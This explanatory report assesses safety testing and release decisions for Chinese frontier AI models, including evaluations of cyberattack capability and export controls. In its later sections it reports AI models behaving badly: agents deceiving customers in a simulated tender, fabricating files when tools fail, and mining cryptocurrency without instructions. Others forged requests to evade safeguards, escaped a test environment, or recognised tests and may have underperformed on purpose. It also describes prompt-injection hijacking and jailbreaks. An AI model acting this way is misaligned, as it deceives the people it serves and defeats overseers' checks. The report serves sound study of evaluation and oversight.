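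In the same announcement, Tencent wrote that it had established an "early-stage recursive self-improvement loop" with the preview, a claim that deserved its own safety test. It said the model had analysed bottlenecks in the system that runs it and carried out several rounds of improvements by itself, raising the system's throughput by 31.8 percent. These improvements mainly made the model cheaper to run, which is a long way from an AI designing its successor. But Tencent advertised signs of recursive self-improvement as a product feature, and only weeks later TC260 named them as a reason for vigilance.

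For the full version, Tencent focused on cyberattacks and biology. Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026) reports that the company restricted the cybersecurity material in training to defensive content, filtering out exploit development, reverse engineering and penetration testing (breaking into a system with the owner's permission). Defenders also use all three, so Tencent gave up some legitimate uses for safety.

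The six marks of a rigorous test help to show how far the Hy4 disclosures go.

1. Threat. Tencent named two, help with cyberattacks and help with harmful biological research. This is much better than a bare claim that the model is safe. But "help with cyberattacks" covers both a beginner who wants a working program and an expert looking for an unknown flaw, and a model could be harmless in one case and dangerous in the other. Tencent's self-improvement claim also makes loss of control a threat worth testing, even though the company's launch statements concentrated on misuse.

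2. Threshold. According to UA.News' *Tencent unveils Hy4 AI model with cyber misuse safeguards*, which relays a report by the Anadolu news agency, Tencent's assessors found "no significant concerns" about cyberattacks in the areas they tested. That is a conclusion without a line to compare it with. For biology, Tencent judged Hy4 more limited at designing open-ended experiments than some of the most advanced models. This is useful information about what Hy4 adds to existing risks, but it makes a poor threshold, because the permitted level would rise every time a competitor released a stronger model.

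3. Version. The effect of the filtering stays with every downloaded copy, but someone could retrain a copy on the missing material. The result that matters is therefore the worst-case test that Tse and colleagues recommend. The August preview needs a separate test. In the model card, Tencent's *Hy4 Preview*, the company describes training data built around the work of its own experts, including security experts. That doesn't mean the preview learned to attack, but a filter announced in November is no evidence about weights that people downloaded in August.

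4. Timing. Tencent had its assessors' conclusion by the time it announced the full model, and planned to publish the weights a few days later. The result could therefore still have stopped the weight release. Hy4 was already running in several of Tencent's cloud and workplace products by then, however, and the technical documentation was due only with the weights. Customers of those products could use the model before they could read how the company had tested it.

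5. Publication. This is where Tencent did best. An 81-page card gives critics something to examine, and a short launch statement doesn't. Length alone proves little, since a developer can fill many pages with general benchmarks. The most valuable pages in any such card describe the tasks, the number of attempts, the tools the model had and the tests it did badly on.

6. Independence. Tencent's own research teams carried out the assessments it cited at launch, and the card added evaluations by third parties. That puts Hy4 ahead of a self-report. How far ahead depends on the terms, above all whether the evaluators could test the model without its safeguards, had enough time, and were free to publish a bad result. The strongest confirmation would come from a group that Tencent didn't choose, working from the downloaded weights.

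Such a group could also check an unusually clear claim about Hy4. If the filtering worked, the gap between the model's performance on repairing vulnerable software and on attack tasks should be much larger than in other models of similar general ability. If a few days of retraining removed that difference, the filter would have delayed attackers only slightly. If the difference remained after a serious attempt to remove it, other developers of open-weight models would have a good reason to copy Tencent's method.

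## Decisions to release, delay or restrict a model

If a model's full abilities might be dangerous, its developer can filter the training data and still publish the model, as Tencent did with Hy4. It can also delay releasing the weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, or withhold them, as Alibaba did with its strongest Qwen model. Each choice also affects what the company earns, so the choice alone doesn't show whether the company made it for safety reasons.

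### What the companies compete for

Z.ai opened GLM-5.2 to paying subscribers on 13 June 2026, according to Dataconomy, and 62 days later it launched GLM-5.3. Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) quotes Bloomberg's description of the company's pace as "iterating fast". At that pace, a two-week test would take up more than a fifth of the time between flagship releases, and a three-month test would end after the next model had come out.

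Asia Society reports that text models earn little in China and that Chinese laboratories now depend on foreign demand to grow. Open weights help them reach foreign users despite a shortage of chips. Lawfare reports that basically every AI researcher its writers met in China complained about a lack of computing power, and practitioners told Asia Society that Huawei's chips are about two generations behind the leading foreign ones. Kyle Chan, interviewed about Moonshot for Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, argues that wide adoption extends a company's influence even when it lacks the hardware to serve every user itself. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* adds that the attention this brings helps start-ups find investors and staff.

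Competition has kept Chinese prices far below American ones. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 cost about a sixth as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for similar coding tasks. But Z.ai has been raising its prices. It charged $3.20 per million tokens (word fragments) of output with GLM-5, according to *GLM-5 Scales Up*, and $4.40 with GLM-5.3, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Its cheapest coding subscription doubled in price, from $27 a quarter to $18 a month ($54 a quarter). Z.ai seems to have been trying to earn more from each customer, rather than competing on price alone, and to do that it needed a visibly better model every couple of months.

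Z.ai also had shareholders to satisfy. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the company's Hong Kong shares fell nearly 4 percent on the day GLM-5.3 launched, and that a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst called its finances "completely unsustainable". He expected greater use of agents to increase its losses, since every task uses computing power.

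The stock listings of Z.ai and MiniMax have made these companies easier to study. In February 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25* described their listing disclosures as a new channel of visibility into the "safety narratives" of major developers. Such narratives are weaker evidence than test results, but a company can be liable for misleading investors. A specific statement in a prospectus about safety staff, spending or a test that every model must pass would therefore deserve more trust than the same statement in a launch post. A general assurance that the company takes safety seriously would deserve no more trust in a prospectus than elsewhere.

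Commercial pressure can delay or limit the release of a model's weights as well as hurry it, even when a company wants to launch the model quickly. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* describes a split inside Moonshot, where the research team favoured open release and the marketing team wanted the stronger revenue of closed models. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Moonshot attached a restrictive licence when it published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026.

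### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on Friday 14 August 2026 and held back the weights until about 28 August. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to the best of his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay before.

The reason was the model's skill at hacking. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* explains that Z.ai specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai's description of the skill in its model card, as "emergent" and developing faster than expected, is therefore only partly accurate. The company was apparently surprised by how far the training carried over from finding flaws to exploiting them.

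The scores in the model card support this account. On CyberGym, which mostly tests finding flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent, up from its predecessor's 77.2. On ExploitGym, which requires working exploits, it solved 130 of 869 tasks with a six-hour limit, up from its predecessor's 39. The best model in Z.ai's comparison solved 293.

Press reports concentrated on the 0.7-point lead over Anthropic's model on CyberGym, which is much less informative because it could easily be chance. Z.ai ran the test once, on 1,507 tasks, so each score has a standard error of about 0.9 points. The 54.4 percent on ExploitBench is the average share of steps towards an exploit that the model completed across 41 tasks, not the share of targets it fully broke into.

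Z.ai gave paying customers access to the model at launch through its API, its coding subscription and its development tool, ZCode, according to the launch post quoted in SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2* (2026). Axios describes a separate programme that gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. Both accounts could be accurate if ordinary customers used the hosted model with its safeguards on while the partners examined its hacking abilities more freely, but this is an inference.

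The dates of earlier releases show that selling access first was not new either. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* and CAISI (2026), the American government's AI testing centre, give two of these dates.

| Model | First public access | Weights | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 13 June (subscribers) | 16 June | 3 days |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | Promised by 27 July, delivered as promised | Up to 11 days |
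| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | About 28 August | About 14 days |

Z.ai gave a new reason for releasing GLM-5.3's weights after the model's launch. The delay was much longer than the company's previous one, but only about three days longer than it could have been for Kimi K3, a competitor's earlier model.

Z.ai said it would use the two weeks to test the model and strengthen its controls. It added safeguards that reject malicious requests but allow legitimate defensive work. It also used its models to look for flaws in other people's software. On launch day it opened a disclosure site that listed more than 2,400 vulnerabilities, over 1,000 of them critical or high-severity, including some in the Linux kernel. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Z.ai alerted affected organisations before it released the weights.

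In early September, after the release, the model card had a long table of capability scores and detailed notes on how Z.ai obtained them, but no results from the two weeks of safety evaluation. It also had no description of what the security partners tried and no comparison of the model with and without its safeguards.

Z.ai also did not publish a finding that would have stopped the release. It announced the length of the delay before the evaluation was over, which suggests that it expected to release the weights whatever the results. A fixed delay makes more sense as a head start for defenders, who need to know how long they have, than as time for a test that could forbid the release. Two weeks is a short head start, since a common deadline for fixing a reported flaw is 90 days. Nobody outside the company could have insisted on longer. Asia Society finds little public evidence that even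 Shanghai AI Laboratory has the legal authority to demand access to a company's model before release.

The new safeguards mattered mostly for the hosted model, because Z.ai could not recall copies of the weights once they were public, and it acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used them. By early September, Hugging Face had counted about 410,000 downloads, including automated ones, and users had uploaded 37 compressed versions and three retrained ones.

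### GLM-5.3-Flash

On 26 August, two days before the delay ended, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3-Flash and published its weights. It has 320 billion parameters, compared with 753 billion for GLM-5.3. Users of platforms such as OpenRouter had already been trying it for some time under the name Ox Alpha, without knowing who had made it.

Anonymous testing of this kind shows a developer what users like and which ordinary tasks the model gets wrong. It could also reveal misuse, if someone looks for it. But the users didn't know they were testing a model related to one whose weights Z.ai was withholding for safety reasons.

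The different treatment may be justified, because a smaller model is usually less capable and it is sensible for a developer to put all of its effort into the most dangerous version. But capability doesn't depend on size alone. GLM-5.3 scored twice as high as its predecessor on ExploitBench, though it was no larger. The GLM-5.3 model card doesn't compare it with Flash. If Z.ai published Flash's score on the same exploit tests, and the score above which it delays a release, readers could see whether it had applied a rule or treated the flagship as a special case.

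### Weaker by design, or closed

Moonshot deliberately limited the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it introduced in late October 2026. The company said it had removed cyber-related material from the model's training data and reinforcement learning environments while keeping general coding skills. It planned to publish the weights by 4 November. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0 percent on the company's internal cyber test, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without the restrictions.

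Many safety claims lack this kind of comparison between two models that differ mainly in the safeguard. Without it, a score can't show whether the safeguard worked. The filtered model failed twice as often as the unfiltered one (19 percent of the time instead of 9.5), but it still succeeded about nine-tenths as often. It also did better than its predecessor, so attackers would still gain something by downloading it. No independent group has confirmed the scores, and they don't show how quickly retraining would restore the missing skills.

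Moonshot also aims not to publish weights that would advance cyber capability beyond the highest level that exists anywhere. This commitment is more definite than Z.ai's, but it has the same weakness as Tencent's comparison for Hy4, because the limit rises as competitors' models improve. The rule also implies that a capability is harmless to publish if it already exists behind someone else's access controls. That is doubtful, because an attacker who can't get past Anthropic's checks gains a lot from a slightly weaker model that has no checks.

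Alibaba released the latest edition of its flagship Qwen series without the weights. Thorbecke mentions the closed release, alongside new guardrails, as part of a trend towards more safety. But leaders of Chinese laboratories had told Asia Society in July that Alibaba's more closed approach to some models was a business decision. Alibaba sells cloud services, which gives it a commercial reason to charge for access to its best model.

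One way to separate safety from other motives is to ask how each decision would have benefited the company if safety had not been a concern.

| Decision | Commercial cost | Commercial benefit | Evidence of a safety motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai delays GLM-5.3's weights | Slower adoption for two weeks | No rival host can undercut it meanwhile | Moderate |
| Moonshot weakens Kimi K3.1 Pro | Lower cyber scores, extra work on the data | Perhaps easier approval for export | Fairly strong |
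| Alibaba keeps its weights | Fewer downloads, less goodwill | Customers have to pay Alibaba for access | Weak |

Moonshot's decision is the best evidence because it made the product worse for some paying customers, but the government's plans could explain part of it. Ding and Anderson connect the weaker models to the export controls China had proposed about a week before Moonshot's announcement. A week is too short to filter the data and train a model of around three trillion parameters, so Moonshot must have started earlier. But Reuters and the Financial Times had reported in July that officials were considering such controls after meetings with large technology companies, and Moonshot could have prepared for them.

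A company's motives for a safeguard help predict what it will do next, although mixed motives don't make the safeguard less effective. If Alibaba keeps its model closed to earn money, it may publish the weights when a competitor's free model takes its customers, regardless of what the model can do.

### The argument over open weights

In a July speech, Xi Jinping expressed both sides of the Chinese debate over open-source AI, urging his audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source" but also warning about the risks, The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports. Open models serve several of Beijing's aims. They spread AI through the economy, a goal of the AI Plus initiative, and Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* adds that they bring Chinese technical standards to developing countries. Kristy Loke,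 writing for Asia Society, considers openness a long-term strategy that doesn't require every model to have open weights.

Developers also argue that open models help defenders. "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces," Z.ai wrote when it announced GLM-5.3. "It must also have an open shield." Its best example is Hugging Face's investigation of the attack by OpenAI agents. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 because the guardrails on American models blocked its requests. Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

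The Hugging Face case shows that a cautious model can fail a defender in an emergency. It is weaker evidence for open weights, because a closed model would also have worked if its developer had cleared Hugging Face in advance. Open weights have two advantages that vetted access can't easily match. A hospital or a small software project can use the model without applying to anyone, and an investigator doesn't have to send confidential files to another company. The case for publishing weights is therefore strongest if many defenders would otherwise lack access, and if they can fix flaws about as fast as attackers can find them. Z.ai's offer to scan open-source projects for bugs would help defenders who lack access even if the weights stayed private.

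Hackers have already used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, according to researchers at the security company CrowdStrike whom Ding and Anderson cite. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to GLM-5.3 by warning that open models close to the frontier in hacking would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He has an interest in saying so because he runs a competitor with closed models, but Chinese developers say similar things. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological abilities, would become strong enough to do real harm.

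Few people in the debate want to close every model or open every model, so they mostly disagree about how far openness should go. TC260's Framework 2.0, the official answer in 2025, warned that open models would make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models", but its only remedy was to assess more thoroughly how security flaws spread from one model to others. The Carnegie Endowment found this unsatisfying. Jamestown now thinks Beijing may introduce "tiered governance" (分级管理), with different rules for different levels of risk. Tiers are only useful for severe risks if somebody measures the risk before a model is uploaded, because later rules can restrict Chinese companies that use the model but can't control copies abroad.

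### The export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports 14 prohibitions and 26 restrictions. The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict exports of tools that use AI to discover vulnerabilities. It was open for comment until 15 November, and Ding and Anderson still described it as a proposal on 17 November.

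For large models, exporters would need a licence to transfer core technology, including the weights, once a model reaches one of three thresholds. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) applies them to existing models:

- At least 10²⁶ computing operations in training. No released Chinese model is estimated to reach this, and the largest are at about 2 × 10²⁵, a fifth of the limit.
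- At least two trillion parameters. Four Chinese models qualified on 20 October, including Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max.
- A place in the global top ten for overall performance, a specialised ability, volume of use, safety, training efficiency or other measures. The draft doesn't name the rankings that count.

Reports disagree about which models the restriction would cover. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes it as covering models that meet a threshold and that the developer also trained on "important data", meaning data whose leak could endanger national security or public safety. Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026) describes meeting a threshold and training on important data as separate grounds for restriction. The first version would cover many fewer models.

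The thresholds are a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. GLM-5.3, whose hacking skills worried its own developer, has less than half the parameters needed to qualify by size, though it could still qualify through the top-ten rule. Oddly, that rule could also bring a model under control because it ranks among the world's safest.

The ministry says the controls would keep AI safe and controllable and prevent attacks on critical infrastructure. The controls also protect Chinese technology from foreign competitors, which ChinaTalk considers the main purpose of the rules for frontier models. The two purposes require different tests, because protecting trade secrets depends on knowing how advanced the technology is, while preventing attacks depends on knowing what an outsider could do with the weights.

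The controls would not end open-weight releases, because technology that is already public is exempt and exports involving open-source AI would get simpler procedures, such as automatic licences. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the proposal does not cover access through a programming interface. The controls would therefore not affect how Alibaba sells its closed model, but they might affect how Moonshot releases a very large model.

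One part applied immediately. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies in advance, even for exports already under way. The form has a question about exports without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases. If so, registration gives the government a chance to request test results before a model is published. Neither the thresholds nor the form calls for a dangerous-capability test, according to ChinaTalk's description.

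In the short run, the draft could make testing worse by encouraging companies to hurry releases. ChinaTalk points out that published technology is exempt, so companies have an incentive to release models above the thresholds before the rules become final.

### Does the pressure cause weak testing?

Chinese developers have several reasons to cut safety testing short. They release models every two or three months, many earn too little, and some already find the existing rules burdensome. Several people told Asia Society that laboratories short of resources are more likely to cut corners. But there is no well-documented case in which a Chinese developer planned a test for severe risks, ran out of time and released the model anyway, so the argument that these pressures reduce testing still depends on motive and opportunity.

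At least four other explanations fit much of the same evidence.

| Explanation | What it accounts for | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Launch pressure | Short tests, release dates fixed in advance | Test plans that shrink as a deadline approaches |
| No duty to publish | Missing results | Results appearing soon after a law requires them |
| Small safety teams | Narrow tests even when time is available | Staff and budget figures, and tests that don't improve with a longer delay |
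| Private testing | Silence from developers that did test | Dated test records that an outsider can inspect |
| Belief that the model trails the frontier | Few tests before 2026, more since | Testing that starts when a model catches up |

Developers have no duty to publish test results, which probably explains why many are missing from the review of 857 releases, but it can't explain tests that were too weak. Some companies do test privately. Z.ai, for example, said it had evaluated GLM-5.3, but it published no results. Anyone who looked only at the model card would have underestimated how much testing the company did, though it isn't known by how much.

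It is hard to tell whether small teams or launch pressure limits testing, because a company in a hurry may also hire few safety specialists. Giving developers more time would help to separate the two causes. A developer that has two months and still runs only a refusal test probably lacks people or interest. If it uses the time to attack its own model with retraining and new tools, the schedule was the obstacle.

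The last explanation has the best evidence so far, the strongest of which comes from comparing two Z.ai releases. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as an American model from February 2026, and Z.ai released its weights three days after opening it to subscribers. Two months later, Z.ai's new model had reached the top of a cyber benchmark, and the company waited two weeks instead of three days. Its competitors, chip shortage and need for revenue had hardly changed, so commercial pressure alone can't explain the longer wait. Moonshot's rule against extending the frontier follows the same logic.

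Two events between June and August complicate the comparison. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Xi gave his speech about loss of control, and either could have made Z.ai more careful. Pressure may still explain why the delay lasted two weeks instead of two months.

If developers did skip tests because they thought their models were behind, that reason is getting weaker. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the UK's AI Security Institute found leading open models trailed closed ones in cyber skills by four to seven months in 2026, down from six to ten during most of 2025. Being behind never fully justified skipping tests, since a model that trails by six months can still be the best one available without a working safeguard. The institute calls the result "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide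 margin*.

The draft export controls unintentionally provide a way to test the pressure explanation. Until the rules are final, developers of models above two trillion parameters have a reason to hurry, while developers of smaller models mostly don't. If, for example, the average testing time in that period fell from 14 days to 5 for large models but only from 14 to 12 for small ones, the extra fall of 7 days would be a reasonable estimate of the deadline's effect. Registration forms and internal test records could supply the dates, but the ministry and the companies would have to share them with someone who has no commercial interest in the models.

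## What testers outside China found

Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it without asking its developer, so foreign testers have examined many Chinese models after release. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, have done the most detailed work. If they find a weakness, that doesn't prove the developer skipped a test, because the developer may have found it too and released the model anyway.

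### Skill at cyberattacks

AISI, a British government body, measures the gap between open and closed models mainly to help defenders. The gap is roughly how long they have to prepare before attackers can use models as capable as today's best without safeguards. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published in July 2026, put the gap at four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

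AISI tested the two models in two ways. The first used 70 short tasks, ranging from exercises for a technical person with little cybersecurity experience to problems for specialists with over ten years of it. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4 Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

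The second was The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 computers and a 32-step attack path. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older.

The four-to-seven-month range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek's V4 Pro. On the simulated network, V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't a leading model for cyberattacks even when it came out. DeepSeek's lag on this test was therefore more than seven months. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has many more short tasks than simulated networks.

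The open models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, one full-length attempt at the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus. V4 Pro refused a few of the short tasks, but safeguards hardly interfered with AISI's testing. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated both open models because it made no special effort to maximize their performance.

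UK AISI and CAISI then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after the model's launch and four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights. The table combines the assessment's results with figures from The Decoder's report on it.

| Model | ExploitBench score | Full control of the target | Average progress through the network |
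|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24.4% | 0 of 41 tasks | Step 11 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | 0 of 41 tasks | Step 17 of 32 |
| Leading US models (average) | 76.2% | 20 of 41 tasks | Step 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the best American models completed it in six or seven. With only ten attempts, K3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 40 percent. The network had no active defenders and had been deliberately built with a route for an attacker, so success there doesn't mean K3 could break into a well-run company.

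The testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which are on in the public versions. The table therefore compares the models' abilities, and the gap would be smaller for an attacker limited to the public versions. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations.

This was one of the few outside results to arrive before a Chinese developer published a model's weights, though it isn't known whether Moonshot took it into account. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the company Frontier Security reported in August that K3 had escaped from a test environment built with AISI's free software, in a test that didn't involve AISI.

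The July estimates may already be out of date. AISI warned that the estimates couldn't be used to predict whether open models would repeat the jump in cyber skills that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had made in April. In August, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, close to the 57.2 percent CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. If an outside tester confirmed Z.ai's score, the lag on this one benchmark would be about four months.

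Outside tests can also correct a developer's account of its own model. DeepSeek's results suggested that V4 Pro was about as capable as American models two months older, but CAISI (2026) put the overall lag at eight months. CAISI had chosen its own tests in advance and reproduced DeepSeek's score on one science benchmark, so the disagreement seems to come from which tests each side used. There is no sign that DeepSeek invented its scores.

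OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 on CAISI's combined scale, and V4 Pro scored 800. A 400-point gap on this scale means a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time.

### Hijacked agents and harmful answers

CAISI's best-known claim about Chinese models comes from its evaluation of DeepSeek, published on 30 September 2025, and concerns agent hijacking. CAISI explains that in this kind of attack, an attacker puts malicious instructions into material that an agent reads while working, such as an email or a website. A hijacked agent follows those instructions and harms its user.

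CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on their users' login details.

The 12-fold ratio doesn't show how often this happened. If it compares average rates, the American rate was at most about 8 percent, because DeepSeek's rate can't exceed 100 percent. But rates of 1 and 12 percent would give the same ratio as 8 and 96 percent, and the risk to a company that wants to use DeepSeek would be very different. The evaluation's jailbreak result is clearer because it gives both rates. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for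 the American models.

CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department and has a political mandate. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary presented the DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates". That mandate could easily influence which models CAISI tests and which findings it puts first. It is less likely to have distorted the measurements, since anyone can download the same weights and run similar tests, although some of CAISI's benchmarks are private.

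A later evaluation, in which a Chinese model did much better, supports this view. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of the 31 publicly known hijacking attacks it tried succeeded. When an automated system searched for new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models, though not as long as the closed American ones. The 12-fold figure therefore describes particular DeepSeek models from 2025 and can't be applied to Chinese models in general.

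For these tests, CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran the model on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai might add to its hosted service. The American models had their public safeguards on. This is a fair comparison for someone choosing between running GLM-5.2 privately and subscribing to an American service, but Z.ai's customers might see different results.

GLM-5.2's safeguards depended on whether a request looked malicious. It refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to build working exploits without an openly malicious purpose. In biology, it answered sensitive questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI measured only whether the model answered these questions and in how much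 detail. It didn't check whether the answers were correct, so the results don't show how much the model would help someone make a weapon.

When Z.ai released GLM-5.2, it had published no results of its own on cyber capabilities, agent security or safeguards. CAISI's report gave users information on those subjects.

### Models that recognise a test

All of these tests rely on models behaving much the same way in testing as in use. In June 2026, Neo Research, a safety-testing laboratory in Singapore, examined whether they do. According to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, the laboratory used a version of an Anthropic test in which a fictional scenario threatens the model's goals or continued operation.

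| Model | Evaluation awareness score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nearly 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 60% |
| GLM-5.1 | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17% |

Claude, the American model, scored highest, so the problem isn't unique to Chinese models, despite the article's headline. Claude's score may be high partly because its developer created the original test, which could make the scenarios more familiar to it, but this is speculation.

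The Next Web describes the percentages as the share of cases in which a model recognised the test and adjusted its response, so they aren't rates of misbehaviour. Recognition is fairly easy to observe, because many models write out their reasoning, which may mention that a situation looks invented. Adjustment is much harder to establish, because the tester needs to know what the same model would have done if it hadn't recognised the test. Neo attributed DeepSeek's low score to limited capability, because V4 Pro's written reasoning showed that it recognised the fiction but it couldn't act on this consistently. The low score therefore doesn't make DeepSeek's test results more trustworthy.

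A simple calculation shows when awareness matters. Suppose a model misbehaves at rate u when it doesn't notice a test and at rate v when it does, and it notices in a share a of runs. The test will then measure a misbehaviour rate of:

u − a(u − v)

If the model notices it is being tested in 60 percent of runs, and misbehaves in 5 percent of those runs and 20 percent of the rest, the test will give a misbehavior rate of 11 percent, little more than half of the 20 percent a user might encounter. If it misbehaves in 18 percent of the runs where it notices, the test will give 18.8 percent, and awareness will hardly affect the result. The awareness score is 60 percent in both cases, so it can't distinguish them on its own.

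A model that detects it is being tested can also deliberately do badly on a dangerous-capability test and so appear harmless. The problem is worst before release, when a tester has no record of ordinary use to compare with the test results.

The evidence that test awareness changes models' behaviour is much weaker than the evidence that it exists. Many of the studies that found an effect used models trained to cheat on tests, or looked at only one task or one model. In two scenarios, researchers found that the older Kimi K2.5 behaved similarly whether or not it wrote about being tested. It wrote about being tested in about 7 percent of runs in one scenario and about 25 percent in the other. Another experiment on the same model reached a different conclusion but used only one benchmark. The effect may well be small for many models, though these comparisons miss cases where a model notices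 the test but doesn't write that it has.

Anzen Research, a little-known group that audited Kimi K3, found that the provider's filter, access to the model's reasoning and the framing of the scenario could each change an estimate several-fold. Neo's figures of 60 percent and 39 percent may therefore reflect the test set-up as much as the difference between Moonshot's and Z.ai's models.

### Kimi's answers and deceptive agents

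In autumn 2026 Moonshot opened an internal investigation into harmful answers from two of its models. Mindgard, a British AI security company whose researchers work at Lancaster University, had tested Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm in July. According to the Israeli news site Ynet, Mindgard got both models to explain how to make biological weapons. Fox News' *Moonshot AI probes Kimi model after bioweapon instruction findings* adds that a Kimi model gave instructions for assassinations.

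Mindgard sells protection for AI systems, so it benefits commercially from alarming findings. Its findings are still credible evidence that Kimi's safeguards can fail, especially since Moonshot didn't dispute them. To judge how serious the failures were, readers would also need the success rate, a comparison with American models and an expert's opinion on whether the instructions would work.

Mindgard also warned that hackers might use K2.6 to run code on Moonshot's computers and connect to the internet. This is an ordinary security problem that Moonshot can fix on its own service, whereas it can't fix harmful answers from downloaded copies.

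Moonshot said it was discussing the findings with Mindgard and welcomed criticism, but it objected to Mindgard publishing them. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, replied that he had told the company on 27 July and had withheld the key details of the method. Moonshot published K3's weights that same day, so the warning probably came too late to affect the release. Moonshot later restricted Kimi K3.1 Pro with the stated aim of limiting hacking skills, which doesn't address the biological answers.

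The Reuters review of Chinese agents, published on 29 September, reported how often agents lied in a simulated business tender. Each agent knew what its product could do and what the customer wanted. According to The Straits Times, Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview each made at least one false claim in 88 percent of sessions, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp did so in 84 percent. After the agents had learned from earlier rounds, the rate of deception rose by 12 to 20 percentage points. American models in the same experiment produced similar results.

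A session counted as deceptive if it contained a single false claim, so the figures don't distinguish an exaggeration from an invented product. The increase is more worrying than the starting rate because a sales agent doesn't have to be trained to lie if it can learn from experience that lying wins contracts.

In another study, researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology gave 11 agents tasks with broken tools or missing files. Agents guessed answers, swapped sources or fabricated files, whether they ran on Chinese or American models. The researchers distinguish this from hallucination because the agents had information showing that the task had failed.

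Chinese developers have also detected and disclosed such behaviour themselves, in two cases that weren't staged. Researchers developing ROME, an agent with links to Alibaba, reported that, without instructions, it had connected to an outside computer and used computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Security systems detected this and stopped it. In September DeepSeek said that agents in its production training system had tried to forge user requests and get round safeguards. It tightened access controls in response.

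Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai didn't respond to Reuters' questions about the review. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot had previously said that they test their systems regularly and update their safeguards. Z.ai had said after an earlier incident that it welcomed scrutiny. RBC-Ukraine, summarising the investigation, reports that Alibaba, Z.ai and Xiaomi are setting up internal teams to assess catastrophic risks.

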